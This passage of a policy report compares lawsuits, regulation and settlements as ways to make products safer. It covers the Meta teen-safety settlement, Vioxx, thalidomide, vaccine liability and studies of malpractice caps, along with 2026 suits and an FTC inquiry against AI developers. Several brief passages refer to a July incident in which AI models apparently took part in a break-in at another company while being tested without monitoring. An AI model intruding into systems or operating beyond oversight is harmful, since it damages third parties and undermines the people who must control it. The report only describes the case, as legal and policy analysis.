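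The groups argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as a factory polluting a town's air. The groups allege interference with public health and with the use of property such as computer systems. The theory does not require a large loss to one victim, a sale, or intent to break into anything. It can also address harm that has not happened yet, which matters for disasters too large for a company to pay for afterwards.

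The groups still have to show standing, the right to sue. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. The groups claim that they diverted resources from other planned work to address the threats from the companies' models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), in which a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The cost of the lawsuit does not count. Each company can also object that the groups would have spent the same money without its models, because four other companies were building similar ones.

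Suing in state court probably helps the groups. The US Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organisation cannot create standing in federal court merely by spending money to oppose a defendant's conduct. California's attorney general would not face a standing problem even in state court, because the Unfair Competition Law lets public officials sue without having suffered a loss themselves.

The groups seek two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar each company from developing or deploying systems more capable than its best system on the day of the complaint. The other would bar the companies from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

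The complaint quotes the companies' leaders to show that the danger is serious. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for example, put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, considers the evidence of safety problems much stronger than the case for this injunction. He objects that the complaint assumes companies can't control a system they don't fully understand, although society permits aircraft and medicines whose behaviour nobody can predict with certainty.

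The first order would also be hard to enforce. A new model might be better at programming and worse at biology, and the judge would have to decide whether it was "more capable" overall. California courts can decline to hear an unfair-competition claim that would require them to set complex economic policy, and the companies will very probably ask the court to decline this one.

The order also fits the July incident poorly. The model mainly responsible was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. A ban on more capable systems would leave OpenAI free to keep testing models like these without monitoring. An order requiring monitoring, isolation and outside inspection would address the known failure more directly, and a judge could check compliance more easily. It would not satisfy the plaintiffs, because they doubt that any existing safeguard can control much stronger models.

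Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have made any substantive rulings.

Florida had already made a narrower request in its consumer-protection suit against OpenAI, asking the judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal reported in November that the motion was still pending. OpenAI answered that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. This could weaken Florida's motion, because a judge has less reason to prohibit what a company has already stopped. The eight states that sued in October also cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face, as Bernard and Hendrix note. The states want to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that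 the models are aligned with human values.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without an injured plaintiff. It can challenge deceptive claims, as well as unfair practices that are likely to cause consumers substantial injury they cannot reasonably avoid. A small harm to many people can count as substantial, so the agency can add up losses too small to justify individual suits.

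The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers became public on September 30, 2026, in Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026). On October 14 the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). It asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26.

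These demands resemble discovery, but the FTC can make them before any lawsuit. A private plaintiff usually has to file a complaint first, and often has to survive a motion to dismiss, before the company produces much. The FTC can ask a court to enforce its demands if a company refuses. The testimony demand also reached Anthropic on the day it was pitching its shares to investors, which gave the inquiry influence it would not have had at another time.

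The FTC protects consumers, and a developer could argue that a break-in at another technology company is outside that role. The agency also usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. But its data-security settlements have often required companies to run a security programme and undergo regular outside assessments for 20 years. Similar terms would give OpenAI's new monitoring the independent check it lacks.

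### How quickly each route moved

Counting from July 21, when OpenAI admitted its involvement, the main steps came in this order:

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days after admission |
|---|---|---|
| Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | July 23 | 2 |
| OpenAI reports its training pause and new monitoring rules | August 26 | 36 |
| Florida asks for outside oversight of new models | September | 42 to 71 |
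| OpenAI and Anthropic sign a White House accord on outside safety checks | September 29 | 70 |
| The FTC demands documents, and eight states sue | October 14 | 85 |
| Four nonprofits sue to stop more capable models | November 12 | 114 |

OpenAI changed its practice before any court or agency could have forced it to. Congress reacted sooner, but only with a bill that would, among other things, require large developers to be able to throttle their models. Swenson reported in November that Congress had still not regulated the technology. The White House accord took ten weeks and sets no mandatory timetable or penalty.

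The company's lead looks smaller if measured from late May, when one of its teams first saw the warning signs. From then, the company took almost eight weeks to stop the tests and about three months to report the broader changes. An outside inspector with access to the team's observations might have acted sooner, but none of the lawsuits could have, because the public did not know anything was wrong.

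OpenAI also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume training. It was already restarting some of the paused research when it published its account in August. Florida's motion could put decisions about resuming training under outside oversight, but more than two months after the state filed it, the judge had not ruled.

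## Social media and Meta: from first suits to a settlement that changed the product

The litigation over social media has ended in lasting product changes that a court can enforce, which no suit against an AI developer appears to have done. In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to restrict how American teenagers use both apps and to pay the states up to $17.1 billion. The settlement is the closest completed example of lawsuits changing a digital product, and it took more than four years to reach.

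### From the first suits to the trial

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal Meta research that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had leaked. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems.

Private suits followed within months. In January 2022 Tammy Rodriguez, a Connecticut mother, sued Meta and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, over the suicide of her 11-year-old daughter. Many other families and school districts later sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube. In October 2022 a panel of federal judges sent the federal cases to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. Around the same time, California's state courts placed their cases before one judge in Los Angeles.

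State attorneys general had been investigating Meta since 2021. In October 2023, 33 of them sued the company together in federal court (TechYes, *The states suing Meta over youth mental health reveal more*, 2023), and others sued in their own states' courts. They alleged that Meta had designed its apps to encourage compulsive use and had misled the public about the risks. They also accused it of breaking the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a 1998 federal statute, by collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

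The first jury verdicts came in March 2026. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for misleading users about safety and failing to prevent child sexual exploitation, PYMNTS (2026) reported. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). The Los Angeles judge refused to overturn that verdict, and Meta appealed in July.

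The companies then avoided several more trials. In May they settled the first federal test case brought by a school district, although they had chosen that case themselves, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies. They could not settle as cheaply with the states. The states' trial against Meta opened in Oakland on August 18, and the two sides announced a settlement eight days later.

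### How plaintiffs got past Section 230

The companies' main defence was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. A New York court had ruled a year earlier that an online service could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it removed other posts that broke its rules. That gave services a reason not to moderate. Section 230 removed that reason by forbidding courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a stranger posts advice on Instagram about starving oneself and a girl follows it, her parents can sue the stranger but generally not Instagram.

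The federal appeals court that covers California applies the shield if the answer to each of three questions is yes:

- Is the defendant an online service?
- Does the claim treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker?
- Did someone else provide the information?

Plaintiffs got past Section 230 mainly on the second question, by attacking a product's design instead of its content. The leading precedent is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video, and many users believed the app would reward them for going faster than 100 miles an hour. Three young men died when their car left the road at about 113 miles an hour, shortly after one of them opened the filter. The appeals court let the parents of two of them sue, because a company can make a filter safer without changing what any user publishes.

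Gonzalez Rogers applied the same reasoning to social media in November 2023, one feature at a time. Her ruling concerned the private plaintiffs' claims that the apps were defective products. Comparing it with the later settlement gives a surprising result:

| Alleged defect | Could plaintiffs sue over it, in her 2023 ruling? | Meta's settlement with the states |
|---|---|---|
| Weak parental controls | Yes | Stronger controls |
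| Weak age checks | Yes | Stronger checks within a year |
| No default limit on time spent | No | Two hours a day |
| No block at night | No | Midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Algorithms that maximise use | No | Teenagers may choose an unpersonalised feed |

Two of the settlement's best-known terms, the time limit and the night-time block, therefore correspond to design claims that the same judge had thrown out. The states could still bargain for these terms because their other claims, such as deception, exposed Meta to large penalties. Gonzalez Rogers had also let the private plaintiffs argue that the companies should have warned users about features that Section 230 protected.

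State courts moved in the same direction. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 does not automatically protect companies from claims about how they design their products, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026).

Design and content are as hard to separate here as they were in Garcia's case. The harm from an endless feed's design depends partly on what other users post, because nobody would stay awake to scroll through dull posts.

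AI developers may have more trouble with the third question. Section 230 protects a company only from liability for information that another person or company provided, and anyone responsible for creating information even "in part" counts as its provider. When a chatbot composes advice on starving oneself, no third party has written it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that Section 230 would not cover AI-generated text, and the two legislators who wrote the law have taken the same view.

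A developer could answer that its model learned from other people's writing and that the user's prompt produced the reply. This argument is more convincing when a chatbot quotes a web page than when it writes a new sentence for a particular teenager. No appeals court appears to have decided the question. When Character Technologies asked Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's suit, it relied on the First Amendment rather than Section 230.

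If Section 230 does not apply, plaintiffs in AI cases can skip an argument that occupied social media plaintiffs for years. Massachusetts sued Meta in 2023 and did not win that argument until April 2026. Jess Nall, a lawyer who defends technology companies, expects the underlying questions about Section 230 and free speech to reach "every AI company and every AI startup" (Gioino, 2026, *Don’t praise Meta ‘for what the court orders them to do’*).

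### What Meta agreed to

The official count of states and territories in the settlement is 51, made up of 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands, according to the Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026). Florida, New Mexico and Texas are not included. News reports gave figures from 29 to 52. The figure of 29 covers only the states in the federal case that was on trial. Meta (2026) counts 52 attorneys general and a total of about $18 billion, rather than $17.1 billion, because it includes Texas, which made its own agreement with Meta for about $1 billion on the same day.

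Meta must pay the 51 at least $12.1 billion over ten years. It owes the other $5 billion only if its rivals accept similar obligations. Meta says this condition applies to YouTube and TikTok, which would each have to adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and pay a matching sum of about $5.3 billion. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the settlement also names Snap. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* explains that Snap would have to adopt the restrictions too, but that the matching payment is required only of companies with annual profits above $10 billion.

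Gioino contrasts this with the 1998 tobacco settlement, which reduced cigarette makers' payments if they lost sales to companies that had not signed. Meta instead pays more if its competitors sign. It may consider $5 billion a fair price for that, since a two-hour limit on Instagram alone could send teenagers to TikTok.

The main terms for users under 18 are these:

| Term | From the start | If rivals adopt similar terms |
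|---|---|---|
| Daily time limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | One hour on each app |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long the limit and block last | Five years | Ten years |
| Like counts | Hidden by default | No change |
| Unpersonalised feed | Available as an option | No change |

Only a parent can lift the time limit or the night-time block, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Neither restriction applies to direct messages. Meta must also mute most notifications during school hours, prompt teenagers to pause after 15 minutes of continuous use, and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Most of these terms last ten years, and they apply only in the United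 States.

Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal on August 26, the day the parties announced it, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

An independent auditor, chosen jointly by Meta and the states, will check compliance every year for five years. Bansal and Hendrix report that the auditor can inspect Meta's raw data and internal documents, question its staff, and take concerns directly to a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices. Meta must write a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but it does not have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. The states must apparently keep the full reports confidential, although JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) notes that the public will get summaries. The courts that approved the settlement can enforce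 it.

This goes well beyond anything OpenAI has accepted over ChatGPT's safeguards for teenagers, which OpenAI can change when it likes. Still, most of Meta's obligations will continue for five years after the auditor's term ends.

### Why Meta settled

In *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections, pay $17 billion* (Smalley, 2026), James Speta, a law professor at Northwestern University, attributes Meta's decision to the growing number of lawsuits, its losses in New Mexico and Los Angeles, and parents' anger. These pressures were not equally strong.

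The $6 million Los Angeles verdict equals about 16 minutes of Meta's revenue, which was $201 billion in 2025. The verdict mattered because thousands of similar suits were pending. If 3,000 were pending and 40% won the same amount, the defendants would owe a total of $7.2 billion. But each plaintiff would have to prove that the apps caused her own illness, and Nall notes that Meta has long argued that nobody can prove this about teenagers who use several platforms.

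The states threatened Meta with much larger penalties. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the four states whose consumer-protection claims were on trial wanted roughly $200 billion. Even a 6% chance of paying that would have had an expected cost of about $12 billion, close to the $12.1 billion Meta guaranteed to all 51 jurisdictions in the settlement. Meta had also seen that juries would penalise it. By August, New Mexico had won judgments of more than $900 million, which Meta is challenging (Fortune, 2026). State enforcement is therefore the most likely direct cause of the settlement, which is encouraging for the ten states now suing OpenAI under similar laws.

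Internal documents made the states' case much stronger. A deception claim requires comparing what a company told the public with what it knew, and usually only the company's own records can prove what it knew. The privacy group EPIC notes that the states relied heavily on research and messages they obtained from Meta in discovery. For example, Meta told the public that it did not allow children under 13 on Instagram, but TechYes reports that, according to the states' complaint, the company received more than 1.1 million reports of such users between early 2019 and mid-2023.

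At the trial, witnesses explained such records to a jury. *Meta Platforms to pay up to USD18 billion* (Cutler, 2026) reports that on August 25 Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, admitted that he had promoted new safety tools for teenagers without disclosing that few had used them in early tests. Other witnesses testified that some of the tools were "designed to fail". Meta announced the settlement on August 26, before its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had testified. The timing suggests that Meta wanted to avoid more testimony, but the agreement is so detailed that the two sides must have been negotiating it for some time.

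The documents came out through Haugen's leak as well as through discovery. The leak came before the first suits and gave lawyers and officials a good idea of what to ask for. Employees of AI developers could also leak documents, but until someone leaks or sues, outsiders may not know that a damaging document exists. Internal research is also better evidence of what a company knew than of what its product caused. A survey in which girls blame Instagram for their unhappiness shows a jury that Meta was warned, but it can't establish that Instagram made any one girl ill.

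Ramakrishnan's warning that liability discourages companies from investigating dangers applies here too. The settlement partly addresses this problem by requiring Meta to share data from consenting users with an independent research foundation, so outsiders will be able to study some of the harms even if Meta stops.

James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, told Bansal and Hendrix that pending bills in California and the evidence at trial had both pushed Zuckerberg to settle. An earlier California law, SB 976, supplied much of the model for the settlement. Enacted in September 2024, it required platforms to limit children's time and night-time notifications and to hide like counts, all by default. An industry group sued, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court blocked the rule on like counts on First Amendment grounds.

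Meta then agreed in the settlement to hide like counts. Settlement is a powerful way to change a product because a company can agree to restrictions that a legislature may not be able to impose. Calvert reports that critics find the deal troubling for the same reason, and that some call it "regulatory capture via litigation". Their concern is legitimate, since a few officials and one company negotiated rules for millions of teenagers without a vote. But the states had a real claim, a judge approved the terms, and Meta was free to continue the trial.

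### How long it took

The wait looks very different depending on where the count begins:

| Starting point | Date | Time until the first required changes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's internal slide on body image | 2019 | About seven years |
| Leak to the press | September 2021 | Five years and three months |
| First wave of private suits | January 2022 | Four years and eleven months |
| States' federal suit | October 2023 | Three years and two months |
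| Start of the states' trial | August 18, 2026 | Less than four and a half months |

*Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the first required changes, including the feed without recommendations, are due in December 2026 and that others will follow in 2027. Someone who was 13 when the research leaked will have turned 18 before any of these changes take effect.

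Meta made some changes earlier. In September 2024 it launched Teen Accounts, which automatically gave teenagers more private and restrictive settings. The launch came 32 months after the Rodriguez suit and 11 months after the states sued, but California also enacted SB 976 that month, so either the suits or the statute could explain the timing. OpenAI's parental controls, which arrived 34 days after the Raines sued, were also voluntary. The comparison suggests that a suit can prompt a company to add safeguards of its own choosing fairly soon, while safeguards that a court can enforce and an auditor can inspect take years.

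Congress was no quicker. In February 2022, a month after Rodriguez sued, senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care in designing features for minors. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. California passed SB 976 within a year of its introduction, then spent much of the next year defending it in court. A state legislature was therefore the fastest to write rules for social media, but the settlement imposed broader changes in nearly every state at once.

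### Will the changes help teenagers?

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, calls the settlement a significant milestone but objects that it lets Meta define harm. He told Ortutay and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*, that a two-hour limit does not make what teenagers see in those two hours any safer. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* criticises the deal for leaving on by default the features that do most to keep teenagers using the apps. Jennifer King of Stanford University points out that infinite scroll remains. Meetali Jain, whose organisation Tech Justice Law also represents families suing AI companies, thinks the deal relies too much on parents.

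New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, stayed out of the settlement and told Fortune (2026) that it was weaker than what his state was seeking. The money may be too small to deter Meta. Spread over ten years, even the full $17.1 billion would cost Meta less per year than 1% of its 2025 revenue, and Meta's share price barely moved when the company announced the deal.

Supporters reply that imperfect limits are better than none. Julie Scelfo, the founder of Mothers Against Media Addiction, called the deal "a critical first step" in Michigan Public's *Lights out, Instagram off?* (2026). Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, which campaigns to protect children from technology companies, argues that Meta has conceded that the law can regulate its design by asking a judge to approve the terms.

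Both sides have a point. The time limit, the night-time block and hidden likes apply automatically, so they will reach teenagers whose parents have never opened a settings page, and they should at least reduce late-night use. The unpersonalised feed works only if a teenager or parent chooses it, and Mosseri's testimony about earlier tools is a good reason to expect that few will. Hutchinson notes that even those who choose it can switch back to recommended posts. The critics are therefore probably right about recommendations, the part of the product most closely tied to Meta's revenue.

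The automatic terms also depend on Meta knowing who is under 18. A 14-year-old who passes as 20 on Instagram gets none of them. Meta has a year to meet accuracy targets for its age checks, and the auditor's findings on those checks may be the most important part of the early reports.

Even accurate checks would not stop a teenager from opening TikTok when Instagram locks. Meta makes this argument partly out of self-interest, but it is right that limiting two apps may only move the problem to others. As of early December 2026, neither TikTok nor YouTube appears to have accepted the terms.

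## Medicines and medical care: does liability make products and treatment safer?

It is too early to tell whether Meta's settlement protects teenagers, so medicine offers a better test of whether liability prevents harm. Patients have sued drug companies and doctors for decades, states have changed their liability rules at different times, and researchers can use hospital records to see what happened to patients afterwards.

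### Vioxx: did lawsuits or science move Merck?

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999, after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for sale in the United States. In March 2000 Merck received the results of a trial with about 8,000 patients. Twenty patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four taking naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation and kept selling Vioxx for another four and a half years.

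| Date | Science and regulation | Lawsuits | Merck's practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2000 | First trial shows the heart attacks | | Sales continue |
| 2001 | FDA warns Merck about playing down the risk | First suits | Sales continue |
| April 2002 | FDA approves a new label | More suits pending | Label describes the trial's results |
| September 2004 | Second trial confirms the danger | Suits still pending | Merck withdraws Vioxx |
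| August 2005 | | First jury verdict | |
| September 2007 | Congress strengthens the FDA's powers | | |
| November 2007 | | $4.85 billion settlement | |

In the second trial, Merck gave about 2,600 people either Vioxx or a placebo to see whether the drug prevented growths in the colon. Each year, 1.50 of every 100 people on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 0.78 on the placebo. Merck announced that it was withdrawing Vioxx on September 30, 2004, about a week after it learned of the danger, although the drug had brought in $2.5 billion the year before.

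The scientific evidence explains the timing of Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx much better than the lawsuits do, since plaintiffs had been suing for three years without stopping sales. Fear of liability may help explain why Merck withdrew the drug instead of adding a stronger warning. In February 2005 an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market, but Merck never brought it back. Selling it after a placebo-controlled trial had shown the danger would have exposed Merck to punitive damages.

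The same clinical trial also gave Merck a defence. If the rate rises from 0.78 to 1.50, about 48% of the events among Vioxx users would not have happened without the drug. That is just short of the more than 50% needed for "more likely than not", so a plaintiff needed further evidence, such as a lack of other risk factors. Merck fought the cases one at a time. The first jury, in Texas, awarded a widow $253 million. A state cap on punitive damages would have cut this to about $26 million, and an appeals court later overturned the verdict. Merck won about two-thirds of the court trials over the next two years.

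Merck then agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle some 27,000 suits by about 47,000 plaintiffs, or roughly $100,000 each before lawyers' fees. It had already spent about $1.2 billion on its defence, and the plaintiffs' lawyers could take up to 32% of the settlement, or $1.6 billion. At that maximum, legal costs came to a little over 80 cents for every dollar that reached the plaintiffs. Long before the settlement, Merck had lost a larger sum, about $27 billion of its market value, on the day it withdrew Vioxx, although part of that fall reflected the suits investors expected.

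The litigation did change some practices. In December 2005 the *New England Journal of Medicine* disclosed that its article on the first trial had left out three heart attacks, after a memo from the litigation suggested that two authors had known about them in time to include them. In 2008 Merck settled a consumer-protection case with 29 states and the District of Columbia for $58 million and agreed to submit new television advertisements to the FDA before running them. Congress had already given the FDA power, in September 2007, to order label changes and further studies of drugs on sale. All these changes came too late to protect patients who took Vioxx between the two trials.

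### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

After an earlier drug disaster, Congress acted much faster. The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea. By the time Grünenthal withdrew the drug in November 1961, it had caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies worldwide, probably more than 10,000. President Kennedy signed a new drug law, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, on October 10, 1962, less than a year after the withdrawal and 87 days after the *Washington Post* reported how narrowly the United States had avoided the same disaster.

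Americans had escaped mainly because of an older statute. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people, and the following year Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Under that law Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly asked thalidomide's American distributor for better data and never approved the drug. The company had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors for testing, so a small number of American babies were born with defects anyway.

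The speed of the 1962 law is slightly misleading, because Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959 and his bill was already before Congress when the thalidomide disaster gave it the votes it needed. The law's best-known rule, that a company must prove a drug works, had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. But the law also ended a system in which a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA failed to object in time, and it required researchers to obtain patients' consent.

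The lawsuits took far longer. In Britain, the first group of families settled in 1968 for 40% of what they might have won at trial, and most of the others had to wait until 1973. By then, regulators had been screening new drugs under the American law for more than a decade.

### When lawsuits drove vaccine makers out

Suits over childhood vaccines show how liability can endanger the supply of a useful product. In 1982 a television documentary claimed that the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough caused brain damage. The claim led to many more lawsuits, according to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Parents filed only nine suits against the vaccine's makers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers left the market. The third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual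 sales of the vaccine.

Manufacturers could not cover a liability of that size with any price increase that parents would accept. Later research traced some of the brain damage to a genetic form of epilepsy, so it is unclear whether the vaccine's safety was the problem. A vaccine also protects people who never buy it, so the maker's revenue is much smaller than the benefit to the public. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for AI because of the same mismatch.

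Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in November 1986, and the compensation programme opened two years later. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. Families do not have to prove that anyone was careless. If the child has an injury on an official list and it appeared within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes the vaccine caused it. For other injuries, families have to prove that the vaccine was the cause. All families must apply to the programme before they can sue a manufacturer, and *Bruesewitz* ruled out suits over a vaccine's design altogether.

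The Act kept manufacturers in business and has paid families more than $5 billion. It also removed most of the financial pressure to improve a vaccine, although that pressure had not worked quickly. A whooping cough vaccine with milder side effects reached American infants only in 1996, 15 years after Japan began using one. The Act required doctors to report certain reactions, to replace some of the information lawsuits would have produced.

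### Federal approval as a floor

Drug approval and tort law address different dangers. Before a drug goes on sale, its maker typically tests it on a few thousand people. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has only a 26% chance of producing a case. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 will have the side effect. The company hears about many of these injuries first, and the threat of lawsuits gives it a reason to update its warnings.

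In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court considered whether FDA approval of a drug's label should protect the manufacturer from lawsuits over inadequate warnings. A clinic in Vermont had injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan into the arm of Diana Levine, a musician. Some of it entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The FDA-approved label warned about the danger of the drug entering an artery but did not tell doctors to use a slower drip, which is safer. A jury found the warning inadequate and awarded her $7.4 million.

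Wyeth argued that state law could not hold it liable for using a label the FDA had approved. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. FDA rules let a company strengthen a warning without waiting for permission, so without clear evidence that the agency would have rejected the change, Wyeth could have obeyed both federal and state law. The Court treated FDA approval as a minimum standard that state law could add to. It also noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that manufacturers had better access to information about their own.

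A year earlier, in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Court had reached nearly the opposite result for medical devices that pass the FDA's most demanding review. Congress had included a preemption clause in the device statute but not in the drug statute, so FDA review gives device makers and drug makers very different protection from lawsuits.

### Four measurements of what liability does

Changes in liability rules allow a better comparison than case histories, which cannot show what a company would have done without lawsuits. Many states have capped damages for pain and suffering (non-economic damages), largely to hold down doctors' insurance premiums. If liability makes care safer, these caps should make it less safe.

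Researchers usually compare the change in states that adopted a cap with the change in other states over the same years. If preventable injuries fell from 500 to 450 per 100,000 patients in states without a new cap but rose from 500 to 522 in states with one, the estimated effect would be a 16% increase, from 450 to 522. This assumes that injuries would have fallen to 450 in both groups without the caps.

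Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, used this method to study hospital safety. Frakes and Gruber (2019) used a military rule that stops some patients from suing. Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, examined childbirth. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, examined inventions after patients sued suppliers of implant materials.

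| Study | Comparison | Sample | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zabinski and Black | Five states that adopted caps in 2003–2005 and 26 that did not | Hospital records, 1999–2010 | Preventable injuries 16% higher after caps |
| Frakes and Gruber | Military patients who could sue and those who could not | Nearly 12 million beneficiaries, 2003–2013 | Without suits, 5% less inpatient spending and 22% less diagnostic testing, with no evidence of worse outcomes |
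| Currie and MacLeod | States before and after changes in tort law | A tenth of births in states that changed their laws, 1989–2001 | Caps raised caesareans by 5% and preventable complications by 6% |
| Galasso and Luo | Patents for implants and for other devices | US patent applications, 1985–1995 | Implant patents 36% lower after suppliers faced suits |

*The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman 2022) describes a 2020 version of the study, which is the source of the hospital result. That version combined 22 measures of patient safety, such as infections and objects left inside patients, because each type of event is too rare to study reliably alone. Payouts per physician fell by 31% after the caps. A 16% rise in injuries is a surprisingly large response to that, for reasons law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom set out in Jotwell, an online law journal. Only about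 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and one in six valid claims goes unpaid. Fewer than 2 in 100 negligent injuries therefore lead to any payment, and the doctor's insurer usually pays it without raising that doctor's premium.

Doctors may also fear suits because of stress, lost time and damage to their reputation. Hospitals pay claims too, and can change their procedures. Both could explain why the effect is larger than the payments alone would suggest. But only five states adopted caps, so some other change in those states could have caused the rise, as Zabinski and Black acknowledged in the draft that Engstrom reviewed.

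The military study supports the opposite view, that fear of suits produces a lot of unnecessary care. Active-duty personnel cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but their families can, and everyone can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber compared these groups and also tracked what happened when base hospitals closed and active-duty patients moved to hospitals they could sue. In both comparisons, patients who could sue received about 5% more care, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). Frakes and Gruber also measured quality of care, including deaths and readmissions to hospital.

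Doctors earned about twice as much for a caesarean as for a normal delivery. Currie and MacLeod argue that this gave doctors a financial reason to operate in borderline cases, while fear of a suit over a botched operation held them back. A cap on damages weakens that fear, so the number of operations rises. Preventable complications also rose, but those that doctors cannot prevent, such as a baby lying feet first, did not change, which makes it more likely that the law caused the rise. The extra operations had no measurable effect on the babies' health at birth.

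They found the opposite when states reformed joint and several liability, the rule that lets a plaintiff collect the whole award from any one of several defendants. Under the old rule, a hospital could have to pay for a careless doctor's mistakes. Where states limited the rule to defendants at least half to blame, caesareans fell by 7% and preventable complications by 13%. The reform reduced some defendants' liability but also made doctors answer more directly for their own mistakes, so who is held liable may matter as much as how much they owe.

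### Why the medical studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from what researchers count. In the draft that Engstrom reviewed, Zabinski and Black found more injuries after caps but no clear rise in deaths, because most of the extra mistakes were not fatal. A study that counts only deaths would miss them. Safety also declined gradually, so a study that ended a year or two after a cap could find no effect.

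The military study may miss some effects for another reason. A base hospital treats soldiers, who cannot sue, alongside relatives who can. If the relatives' right to sue makes the hospital improve its hygiene or checklists, the soldiers benefit too. The comparison would then detect changes in decisions about individual patients, such as ordering another scan, but not safety measures that protect every patient. Zabinski and Black compared entire states, so their estimate includes both kinds of effect. Both findings can therefore be right, since liability can lead doctors to order tests of little value and also lead hospitals to prevent more injuries.

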